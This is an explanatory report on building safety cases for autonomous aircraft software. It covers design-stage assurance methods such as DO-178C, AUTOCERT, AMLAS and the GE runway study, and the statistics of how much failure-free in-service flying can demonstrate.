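# In-service flight evidence in safety cases for autonomous aircraft software

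## Safety cases and the kinds of flight evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies and armed forces write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and aircraft, especially in Britain, where the practice grew out of dissatisfaction with rule books. Until 1974, British safety law consisted largely of specific instructions for particular industries. Governments added instructions after accidents but could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals and let employers decide how to meet them. In 1988, a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to regulations that made safety cases compulsory offshore. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*,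 guidance from Britain's regulator of military flying, the Military Aviation Authority, is based on a principle drawn from this history, that the people who run a dangerous activity know best how it works and so should be the ones to argue for its safety.

The argument in a safety case is the explanation of why the evidence gives good reason to accept the claim. The claim is a statement of what the operator wants to establish, and the evidence is whatever people have learned about the system by observing, analysing, testing or simulating it. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the argument is the part that teams most often leave out, and many safety cases it has seen were really stores of documents. The Authority compares the task to that of a defence lawyer, who can't win an acquittal by handing the jury a box of papers and has to explain how they support the plea. Unlike a defendant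 in a criminal trial, though, a system is presumed unsafe until its owner shows otherwise.

Take an uncrewed helicopter that delivers supplies, and the claim that the aircraft lands safely at unprepared sites. As it stands nobody could support or refute this. It leaves open what equipment the helicopter carries, what sort of site and weather it has to cope with, and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the owner narrows it to clearings above a certain size, by day, in winds below a certain speed. These limits are the operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which the software has to work. Two sub-claims might then hold up the main one:

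- The software accepts only sites that are fit for landing. Under this go a written list of what makes a site fit, laboratory tests of the sensors against slopes and obstacles of known size, and flights over surveyed ground that compare the software's verdict with the surveyors'.
- The software breaks off the approach if the site stops being fit. Under this go simulations in which a vehicle enters the clearing at different moments, a mathematical proof that the command to climb away overrides the command to land, and test flights in which somebody really does drive a vehicle into the clearing.

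The argument is that a helicopter will not land on a bad site if it starts only towards good sites and leaves any that turn bad. When this argument is written down, a reviewer can see that it leaves out the approach path. The helicopter could still hit a tree on the way down to a good clearing, so the case needs another sub-claim about the path. A reviewer with only the test reports would find this gap much harder to notice.

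### The pilot's place in approval

Autopilots have held aircraft straight and level since 1914, and modern ones can fly almost an entire flight, including landing a fast jet on a pitching carrier deck. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello (2020) distinguishes this kind of automation from autonomy by whether the system has to respond to situations its designers did not anticipate, for which a crewed aircraft depends on the pilot's judgement. An autopilot carries out a well-defined task with a predetermined response, such as holding an altitude or flying a published approach. It could fly a helicopter down to given coordinates, for example, but autonomous software would be needed to choose the clearing in place of a pilot.

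The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, defines "autonomous" differently. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) applies the word only to single tasks, never to a whole aircraft, and sorts automation by what remains for the pilot to do. Assistive automation helps the pilot with a task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot watches, ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no watching while it runs, but the pilot may have to do the task in conditions that the automation cannot handle. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task.

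The two definitions classify even some ordinary systems differently. A drone that loses its radio link and flies home along a fixed route is autonomous under the FAA's definition, because nobody can intervene, but merely automated under Costello's. Software that picks a landing site while a safety pilot sits with a hand near the controls is autonomous under Costello's definition but not the FAA's. A safety case has to address both how much of the pilot's judgement the software replaces and whether anyone is there to correct it. The difficult cases are aircraft whose software replaces much of that judgement with nobody there to correct it. For these, the FAA asks for appropriate behaviour in all possible operational conditions, which is more than any test programme could sample.

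Approval has so far required less evidence because a qualified human is responsible for the flight. When the US Navy's airworthiness engineers clear an aircraft, they certify that a qualified pilot can carry out the mission in it safely. Costello, a naval officer, describes this as an engineering process in which specialists review the evidence in their own fields. Pilots are qualified separately. They must log a minimum number of hours and show that they know the procedures, but the commanding officer will not sign them off as fully qualified until he or she trusts their decisions when things go wrong. The engineers do not have to foresee every situation because they can rely on the pilot's judgement, and the commanding officer can rely on the engineers to have checked the aircraft.

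This reliance on people takes up much of a written safety case. The worked example in the British manual is the claim that the aircrew are competent for their task, which rests on sub-claims that they are qualified, that they have flown recently enough, and that examiners assess them at intervals. The evidence includes course reports, instructors' certificates, flying logbooks and proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month. The Military Aviation Authority expects a claim of this kind in almost any safety case, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft alike. When software takes over the pilot's decisions, much of that part of the argument no longer applies, and claims about the software have to replace it. No commanding officer has supervised the software for years, as one might have supervised a pilot, but the software can have something like a logbook, which is a large part of the appeal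 of flight evidence.

Responsibility also has to move. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA states that an AI system may control some flight functions but "is not accountable for anything". The FAA holds that as software takes over work people used to do, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer. A pending US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would also shift some responsibility to the company that runs the flights. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule would certify no individual pilots and would make the operating company responsible for compliance. Staff called flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that many operators objected to losing direct control. The rule is not yet final.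 Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, found it still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the statutory deadline. If it takes effect in this form, an organisation will answer for each flight, and because it cannot rely on its own airmanship when the software encounters a new situation, it will need reasons to trust the software beforehand.

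### How aviation assures software

Civil aviation seldom gathers those reasons into one safety case. The manufacturer argues for the design, the maintenance organisation for the upkeep and the airline for the operation. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this division works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting, which a helicopter looking for a clearing to land in does not have.

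The design side relies mainly on two industry standards. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems. Under it, engineers list what each system does, rate the severity of a failure from no safety effect to catastrophic, and assign a development assurance level from E up to A. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets the software objectives for each level. Level E has none, level D has 26, level C has 62, level B has 69 and level A has 71. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of the work. The objectives concern how the developers worked and what records they kept. They cover whether every requirement traces to code and every piece of code traces back to a requirement, whether reviewers examined both, and how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. Tests must run every statement in the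 program at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This evidence is mostly about a process, and its amount grows with the harm a failure could do. It gives good grounds for thinking that the software meets its requirements. It does not yield a failure rate, and DO-178C does not assign one to any software level. It is also poorly suited to software that has learned its task from data, because conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. In 2024 the FAA acknowledged that the industry had no method for assuring software whose design nobody can fully explain.

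A safety case gives developers more freedom in choosing what evidence to offer. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) wanted developers to certify software using explicit evidence about the product, rather than the older approach of relying on their having followed a standard process. They built part of a preliminary case for the Swift, an uncrewed aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center. They wrote the upper levels of the argument by hand, starting from a hazard analysis, and used a program to generate the lower levels from formal proofs that the flight software had certain safety-relevant properties.

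Everything in that case, like everything DO-178C requires, is design-stage evidence. The term covers whatever people produce before the aircraft flies missions, including requirements, hazard analyses, reviews, proofs, simulations and laboratory tests, but not test flights.

### Where flight evidence comes from

Flight evidence is any evidence from flying the aircraft. It has four sources, which can be told apart by who chose the conditions.

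In a developmental test, engineers set the conditions and script the flights to check whether the system meets its written requirements. They can repeat a run or change one thing at a time. In an operational test, the conditions come from a real mission or a good imitation of one, with a mix of places, weather, tasks and people that resembles real use. The testers want to know whether the system suits the job. An aircraft can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other. In the US Navy's AACUS helicopter trials, Costello found that the software landed the aircraft under controlled conditions but could not complete the task in situations that nobody had anticipated.

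In restricted early service, an aircraft does real work for customers within limits on where, when or over whom it may fly. Much American drone flying beyond the operator's sight has been done this way. NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025), a notice from the US business aviation association, describes an industry that depends on "a web of waivers and exemptions". The FAA also runs trial programmes. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the second phase of one, BEYOND, will look at flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The regulator has a large say in the conditions of such flying. A good record over empty farmland comes from real missions but includes no flights over towns. Operators nevertheless want credit for such records. DLA Piper notes that trade associations asked the FAA for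 a simplified route into the new rule for companies that had flown safely under waivers.

Routine service comes next, when the aircraft operates under a standing approval and demand decides where it goes. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) puts the number of drone operators with certificates under Part 135, the US rules for charter and commuter carriers, at seven. Flight hours accumulate fastest in routine service, but they usually come with less detailed records than test hours. A test team instruments the aircraft and watches each flight closely, while an airline or delivery company records what its business needs and what the regulator requires.

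British military rules define "in-service" more narrowly than many engineers do. In the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, the regulation that makes safety cases compulsory for most UK military aircraft, it means the phase after development, when the aircraft does the training or operations that the forces bought it for. Development flying needs a separate safety case because that case can rely on the trials crew's special skills, a tightly controlled environment and the approval process for each trial. The in-service case may have to cover flights anywhere in the world, in poor weather, by any qualified front-line crew, however inexperienced. Its owner must keep it live and review it at least once a year.

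The British term therefore excludes operational tests that take place before the end of development. This report includes them by defining in-service flight evidence as flight evidence gathered under mission conditions, whether in operational tests, restricted early service or routine service. The definition excludes developmental tests. For the argument in a safety case, whether the conditions matched those of real use matters more than the programme's official phase. The drawback of the wider definition is that it covers both operational tests, which may still have a safety pilot on board, and routine flights, which may not, so an argument that uses either has to make clear which it was.

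This flying raises three questions for the safety case. The first is how much it shows, since the accidents people most want to rule out are so rare that an unsafe aircraft could fly for a long time without having one. The second is how to combine flight hours with the earlier design-stage evidence, which is of a quite different kind and may already have persuaded people that the aircraft is safe. The third is what the finished case does. Some specialists think a good safety case proves that a system is safe, while others think it records why responsible people believe it is.

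## What a safety case written before flight can establish

Engineers can trace a safety argument from a whole aircraft down to single lines of code before the aircraft flies. Denney and colleagues did this for one branch of their preliminary safety case for the Swift, an electric flying wing still in development. The Swift carries batteries that can explode, and it glides so well that it could travel a long way after losing power. Its flight team had not done a full hazard analysis, relied mainly on keeping any crash inside the test range, and treated the software as secondary. Denney and colleagues considered the software more important because flights beyond the pilot's sight would depend on the autopilot.

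They began with the hazard list for an older NASA drone that shared much of the Swift's software, added failures they thought of themselves, and asked an expert on the aircraft to check the additions. They then rated each hazard by likelihood and severity and wrote safety requirements for the unacceptable ones. For example, they rated a failure of the autopilot's control module as probable and major, so they required a backup autopilot to take over within a set time. The ratings were guesses, as they acknowledged, and did not reflect the Swift's actual risks.

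### From a safe aircraft to one line of code

The hand-built upper part of the case starts from the claim that the Swift is safe at a given site, in given weather, on a specified mission and in a specified configuration. One branch deals with failures during descent. It narrows from failures of the aircraft to failures of its electronics, then of the software, and then to the claim that the autopilot is correct. The branch ends with the claim that the code correctly computes the command to the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft.

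The rest of the branch came from AUTOCERT, a program that compares source code with a mathematical specification. AUTOCERT starts at line 542 of the autopilot code, which sets the aileron command, and works backwards. The command depends on the roll error, which is the difference between the current roll and the desired roll. The desired roll depends on the heading error, and the desired heading depends on the line between two waypoints and how far the aircraft has strayed from it. At each step AUTOCERT generates formulas, called verification conditions, that must be true if the code is right. For example, when a heading error exceeds half a turn, the code subtracts a full turn, and the formula is true if the result is still a heading error. AUTOCERT generated 51 formulas for the aileron command, and five automated theorem provers together proved them all. Other programs turned the formulas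 and proofs into claims and evidence and attached them to the hand-built part.

These proofs show only that the code combines the right kinds of quantity in the right order, which is less than the words "correctly computes" suggest. They don't cover the routine that converts a roll error into an aileron command, because AUTOCERT accepts the specifications of such routines as given and leaves engineers to inspect or test the routines. One axiom is that a heading correction with its sign reversed is still a heading correction. The code sometimes has to reverse the sign, but with this axiom the proof would also succeed for code that did so at the wrong moment and turned the aircraft away from its track. Denney and colleagues described the axioms as preliminary and not yet validated. The proof also rests on 20 stated assumptions about the inputs, including that the variable for the current heading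 holds the current heading.

The finished fragment contained 220 claims, of which 152 came from AUTOCERT. Denney and colleagues could trace 157 of the 220 claims, about 70%, to evidence. The fragment addressed two of the 14 component failures on their list, or 14%. The second figure is the better guide to the aircraft's safety, because AUTOCERT can add dozens of claims about one aileron without addressing any of the other twelve failures.

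Denney and colleagues also tried to quantify their confidence in the claim that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which the wing meets the air. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their confidence in the proof and in the calibration of the airspeed sensor at 0.9 each. They used a network of probabilities to combine these ratings with estimates for other sources of doubt, such as whether the specification used the right formula, and got about 0.73 for the claim. Most of the inputs were expert judgements, and the team acknowledged that choosing such numbers without data was a problem, so the figure is best read as an illustration that a claim can be fairly uncertain even when it has a very good proof.

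### When software learns its task from data

A reviewer of the Swift's code can at least point to line 542, but a neural network has no line of code that recognises a runway. Developers give it many examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs come close to those answers. The examples take the place of a detailed specification. Safety depends on how the network performs on other inputs, and proofs are of limited help with this. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the network's output, but according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), such proofs do not yet scale to the networks that many industries use.

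Their method, developed at the University of York and known as AMLAS, builds a safety case for a learned component alongside the component itself. It has six stages, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car:

1. Safety engineers derive the detector's requirements from an analysis of the whole car. It must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The evidence is a description of the car, its surroundings and the detector's job.
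2. The team translates these requirements into something it can measure. Here it is a score of at least 0.90 on a standard scale that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed ones. The detector has to reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. Expert reviews or simulations provide evidence that a detector with this score would meet the original requirements.
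3. The team collects data and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also adds artificial images because there are too few with heavy rain. This stage yields a record of where the data came from and the results of the checks.
4. Developers train many candidate networks and choose one. They keep a log of their decisions and test the candidates on images held back from training.
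5. People independent of the developers test the chosen network on new images, which they pick to be difficult, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Besides the test results, they may supply proofs about small disturbances.
6. Engineers install the network in the car's own computer and repeat the tests there, because a smaller computer may store the network's parameters less precisely. They also record what they have assumed about the car and its surroundings, and plan how to monitor those assumptions in service.

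The car gets many frames of each stop sign, so it can miss the sign in one frame and detect it in another. At 95% per frame, the detector would miss two frames in a row only once in 400 times if misses were independent. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a branch or a bank of fog that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The car's safety therefore depends on how misses cluster on real roads, which the score of 0.90 does not measure. Paterson and colleagues say the open questions for their method include which precise measures to choose and how to justify the data from a safety point of view.

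AMLAS covers one component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is its companion for the whole system. Under SACE, engineers define an operating context, which includes the system's operating domain, the tasks it performs autonomously and the scenarios it will meet. They identify hazardous scenarios in that context, write a concept for operating safely despite them, and carry the resulting requirements down through the design. They must also argue separately that the context is defined well enough and that the list of hazardous scenarios is sufficient.

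SACE's main addition is a second branch of argument about what happens outside the operating context. Suppose the supply helicopter may land only in winds below a certain speed, and the wind rises above that speed during an approach. A case that covered only permitted winds would not address this situation. SACE requires the engineers to show that the helicopter detects the limit, crosses it safely, and can minimise risk beyond it. Hawkins and colleagues restrict the guidance to activities before deployment and leave safety management in service to others.

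### The FAA's runway alignment study

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt at such an argument for aircraft. Engineers at GE carried out the study with FAA sponsorship, but it does not represent FAA policy. It considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate units. In each unit, a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the study assigns the system to level A, the most demanding assurance level.

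They organised the argument around the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards for software that those standards don't fit. A product needs three properties:

- Intent means that the written requirements correctly and completely capture what the product should do. For a learned component, the premises are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious samples, and that nobody uses the network outside the task it was trained for.
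- Correctness means that the product meets its requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. The premises concern the training process, the separate data for the final checks, and the results of those checks, both on the trained network and on the version installed in the aircraft's computer.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product which the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact. The premises are that engineers have identified every way in which the component could contribute to harm, and that a requirement deals with each of them.

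Innocuity was the hardest to argue. In ordinary software a reviewer can look for code that no requirement calls for, but nobody can separate the parts of a network needed to meet the requirements from the rest, so Paul and colleagues examined failures instead. They also found that a network can harm the aircraft without malfunctioning. It may get an ordinary image wrong because it was never trained on one like it, and the unit cannot detect the error because it has no other source of information. They counted any such error as a failure if it could contribute to harm, and left downstream equipment to handle it. The design therefore has three units, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

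The remedy works only if the networks make different mistakes. If they were trained on the same images, a wet runway could cause the same error in all three, and the flight management system would detect no disagreement. Paul and colleagues offered redundancy as a simple illustration and noted that other solutions exist. An announcement is also of little use in the version of the system without a human supervisor, unless another part of the aircraft can act on it.

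Paul and colleagues used an existing public set of about 180,000 training images from a flight simulator, all showing one runway from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. The data set's creators had reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network small. The results varied greatly with the light. A network trained on morning images had an error score of 2.3 on other morning images and 103 on night images. Training on all conditions reduced the night score to 15.7, still more than four times the score in any daytime condition. No airline would accept this network, but Paul and colleagues wanted to learn what an argument for such a system must contain, and did not claim to have evidence for every premise. They left open how to define an unusual image, how to assign a network a failure probability, and how to test whether a data set represents complicated real conditions.

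### What design-stage work leaves open

All of these arguments depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check at a desk or in a laboratory. Four of them recur.

| Assumption | Swift | AMLAS and SACE | Runway study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | An older drone's list, plus brainstorming and one expert's check, covers the dangers | The system-level analysis behind the component's requirements is right | The listed failures are enough, though the list is not exhaustive |
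| Test data resemble the real environment | Sensor readings match the aircraft's true state | German images from a different camera suit a car on British roads | Simulated images of one runway suit real landings |
| The simulation or test platform matches the real system | Equations for small movements describe the whole flight | The test computer behaves like the one in the vehicle | A simulated Cessna can stand in for the real aircraft |
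| People use the system as expected | The crew calibrates the heading before each flight | Anyone who takes control outside the operating context does so safely | A supervisor, if there is one, acts on a failure announcement in time |

Of the four, flying is best at checking the simulation. The Swift's flight team tested its aircraft first on a desktop computer, then with the real ground stations, then with the real flight computer and actuators but simulated sensors, and finally in flight. On some flights the pilot held a set speed and altitude and then moved the controls in a fixed sequence, so that engineers could work out from the recordings how the aircraft responded. If it doesn't respond as the model predicts, the model is wrong. Pilots' general impressions are much weaker evidence. The team treated pitching as independent of rolling and turning, which is accurate only for small movements.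 It was reassured that pilots hadn't noticed otherwise on earlier flights, but pilots who fly gently wouldn't notice. Some simulated results will never be checked in flight. For example, no one will blind all three cameras during a landing with passengers on board.

Flying can also test whether the data were realistic, but only for the conditions in which the aircraft flies; a summer of flights would produce no images of snow. An aircraft with the runway system could record real images at night while an accurate satellite receiver measured its position, and engineers could then compare the network's errors with those in the simulator. Without the independent position measurement, they could not tell which images the network got wrong.

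Developmental tests can easily fail to show whether people will behave as expected, because test crews are skilled and follow a script. The Swift's crew has to turn the aircraft around on the ground before each flight, because iron on board disturbs its magnetic compass. If a hurried crew skipped this step, the heading variable would no longer hold the true heading, and all 51 proofs would rest on a false assumption. Operational tests and routine service can reveal how often ordinary crews skip such steps, but they can't guarantee that future crews will be as careful.

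Flying can show that the hazard list is incomplete but never that it is complete. Paterson and colleagues report that a team used AMLAS for software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, and discovered only after deployment that the software could correctly detect a cancer yet mark too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had not included this hazard, so the team had to reopen the analysis. Flying an aircraft may reveal a missing hazard in the same way if the hazard occurs while someone is collecting data and they recognise it. A hazard that arises on average once in 100,000 flight hours has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a 1,000-hour test programme.

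## How much failure-free flying shows

The formula behind that 1% also gives the number of failure-free hours a test programme would need. It assumes that an aircraft fails at a constant average rate of r per flight hour and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. If T hours of flying are divided into n short slices, the chance of a failure in one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices without one is about (1 − rT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. For a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours and 1,000 hours of flying, the chance of no failure is about 0.99.

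To rule out a failure rate r, an engineer can find the number of hours T that an aircraft with that rate would have only a 5% chance of flying without a failure. Solving exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives T = 2.996/r, or roughly 3/r. After that many failure-free hours, she can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. For 99% confidence, she needs about 4.6/r hours.

| Rate to rule out | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop (95%) |
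|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

The 95% is a property of the test. If twenty companies each tested an aircraft that just missed the target, on average one aircraft would still fly without a failure and pass.

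Civil aviation applies the figure in the bottom row to each catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner, that is, each distinct way its systems could cause a disaster. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of workshop slides on air taxis and other new aircraft, explains where the number came from. When regulators wrote the rule, airliners had about one fatal accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, which allowed each one to occur once in a billion flight hours. The same calculation for small single-engine aeroplanes, which had a worse accident record and were assumed to have only ten such conditions, gave once in a million hours. These are design targets for equipment, and NASA warns against treating them as the safety level of actual flying, which also depends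 on weather, maintenance and the people involved.

Scheduled US airlines flew about 192 million hours from 2010 to 2020. At that pace, they would need about 170 years to reach 3 billion hours. Targets closer to everyday accident rates take fewer hours to demonstrate. In NASA's comparison of general aviation, rotorcraft had about 0.82 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous helicopter does better, an operator would need about 365,000 hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 helicopters, each flying 1,000 hours a year, could reach that total in under four years.

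### Landings, and the first failure

Some failures are better counted per decision than per hour. The supply helicopter chooses a site once per landing, regardless of flight length, so the relevant measure is the probability p of a bad choice at each landing. The chance of n good choices in a row is (1 − p)^n, which for small p falls to 5% at about n = 3/p. Ruling out a rate of one bad choice in 1,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 landings without a bad choice. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions of the rule, per hour for software that runs continuously and per demand for software that acts only when called on.

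Whether experience is counted in hours or landings can make a large difference. In 3,000 hours, a helicopter on ten-minute hops makes 18,000 landings and one on three-hour trips makes 1,000. If neither ever picks a bad site, the first record rules out rates above one bad choice in 6,000 landings, and the second only rates above one in 333.

A failure during the test need not mean rejection, but it increases the number of flying hours required. At a rate r, the chance of at most one failure in T hours is exp(−rT)(1 + rT), which drops to 5% at T = 4.74/r. To rule out a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours at this 5% level, a team needs 3,000 hours with no failures, 4,740 with one, or about 6,300 with two.

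These figures assume that nobody repairs the software during the test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that developers of such software commonly have to remove every known fault. A failure during the test then leads to a repair, so the aircraft finishes the test running a different version of the software.

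### Two warnings from 1993

The best-known accounts of this limit appeared in the same year. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. Software doesn't wear out, and it is either right or wrong for any given input, so they first had to explain how it can have a failure rate. They argued that the software's surroundings supply its inputs at random. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, and if each has the same small chance of exposing a fault, failures over time follow the exponential formula.

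A system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too little evidence to judge the system reliably. To limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of accepting one ten times worse to 1%, the tester would have to wait for the third failure, which would take 342 years.

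Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it is found, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For six programs from an earlier experiment, assuming the trend held perfectly, the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Redundancy can make software far more reliable, but only if the redundant versions rarely fail together, which is hard to test. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system uses the majority output, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together only once in a few billion hours. But if two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the developers could test for a century and probably never see it happen. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs,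 the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The three neural networks in GE's runway study may not fail independently either, and no practical number of landings would settle the question for such a demanding target. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept much weaker requirements or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither option very appealing.

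In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer should believe after watching software run without failure. They began with an observer who knows almost nothing beforehand and gives every possible failure rate equal weight. After T hours without failure, this observer's probability that the software will run for at least t more without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer gives the software a 99% chance of running ten more without failure, an even chance of another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of another million. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

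The same observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/T, which is consistent with an even chance of flying the next T hours without a failure. A rate just under 3/T would still cause nearly three failures on average in those hours. The even chance is an average over all the rates that remain possible.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such an observer is rather unrealistic, because people who test software usually know something about how it was built. They therefore worked out how confident someone would have to be beforehand to give even odds of a million further failure-free hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start at 46%, so the test added four percentage points. Almost all the confidence came from the prior belief, which is why later methods concentrate on prior beliefs that people can defend.

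Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They reported that some practitioners they respected wanted to drop failure probabilities for software altogether. Others cited the paper's argument in defence of DO-178B, which, like its successor DO-178C, relied on good practice instead of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. Testing cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, but that is no reason to think good practice achieves it. Anyone who says one set of practices is better than another is also making a claim about how often accidents will follow, which is a matter of probability.

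They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although others often attributed one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Faster computers have moved it, because engineers can now simulate far more operation than they could in 1990. Doubts about the simulator, and about the program that checks each result, then matter more than the shortage of hours.

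### What the 3/r rule assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to infer a reliability figure directly from their operating hours. They describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, the rule requires only 30 million failure-free hours. Ladkin and Littlewood still reject the inference because nobody has shown that the rule's conditions hold.

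A constant failure rate is the hardest condition to check. An aircraft's failure rate is presumably higher in fog than on a clear day, and an average over both is useful only if future flights have the same mix. Statisticians can test whether the rate drifts over time, but only if there have been failures. The trend test in NIST's *How can Bayesian methodology be used for reliability evaluation?*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, compares the gaps between successive failures, and its tables start at four failures. A team with no failures therefore has to argue for a constant rate on engineering grounds.

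Flights are not independent if something left over from one affects the next. Restarting the computer between flights helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so each run begins with data left from the previous one. Failures may also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 analysis that covers self-driving cars, finds that failures add more to the amount of further testing needed when they are consecutive.

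The software also has to stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) limits its calculations that assume a constant failure rate to a finalised version in an unchanging environment, and notes that developers of self-driving cars usually update them while road testing continues. If an aircraft flies 1,000 failure-free hours on each of three versions, the newest version alone has enough hours to rule out only failure rates above one per 333 hours. Counting any of the other 2,000 hours requires a separate argument about what changed between versions.

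A flight record can show failure-free hours only if someone notices every failure. If the supply helicopter chooses a slope that is too steep but does not tip over, the log may record a normal landing. If observers catch only half of all failures, an aircraft that fails once in 1,000 hours appears to fail once in 2,000, and ruling out a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours takes 6,000 apparently failure-free hours instead of 3,000. Ladkin and Littlewood ask for perfect detection, including of failures masked by other failures. This is especially hard in routine service, where records are less detailed.

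Finally, before flying starts, the team must decide when it will stop. Suppose it plans 3,000 failure-free hours, has a failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 hours under the one-failure rule. Each rule alone would pass an aircraft that fails on average once in 1,000 hours 5% of the time. Using one after the other raises that chance to 7.6%, and extending again after a second failure raises it to 9.4%.

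Restarting the clock after each failure is much worse, because a team that flies until it has 3,000 failure-free hours in a row will always succeed eventually. If its aircraft fails on average once every 1,000 hours, the team will need 19,000 hours on average, but its record will look perfect if it presents only the last 3,000. A company creates the same bias if it operates several types of drone and shows a regulator only the type with no failures. Approval rules that fix the number of hours in advance limit this kind of selection.

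### Pooling a fleet's hours

Operators can collect hours faster by flying more aircraft. If the times between failures are exponentially distributed, only the total flight hours matter, so 100 aircraft flying 30 hours each provide as much evidence as one aircraft flying 3,000 hours. Military testers have long used this property. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes test plans that judge a system by the total test time accumulated by the time a set number of failures has occurred.

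Flying many aircraft at once saves time only if the failure rate doesn't depend on how long the software has been running. Suppose a counter in the flight computer overflows after 50 hours without a restart. One aircraft running for 3,000 hours would reveal the fault, but 100 aircraft that each run for 30 hours would not. Butler and Finelli note that when the rate varies with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in a mission, which takes even more testing.

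Pooling also averages over different kinds of flying. Suppose a fleet has flown 27,000 failure-free hours over farmland and 3,000 in the mountains. The total of 30,000 hours rules out an average of one failure in 10,000 hours, but the mountain hours alone rule out only an average of one in 1,000. If the operator later moved most of its flights to the mountains, it could not rely on the pooled figure.

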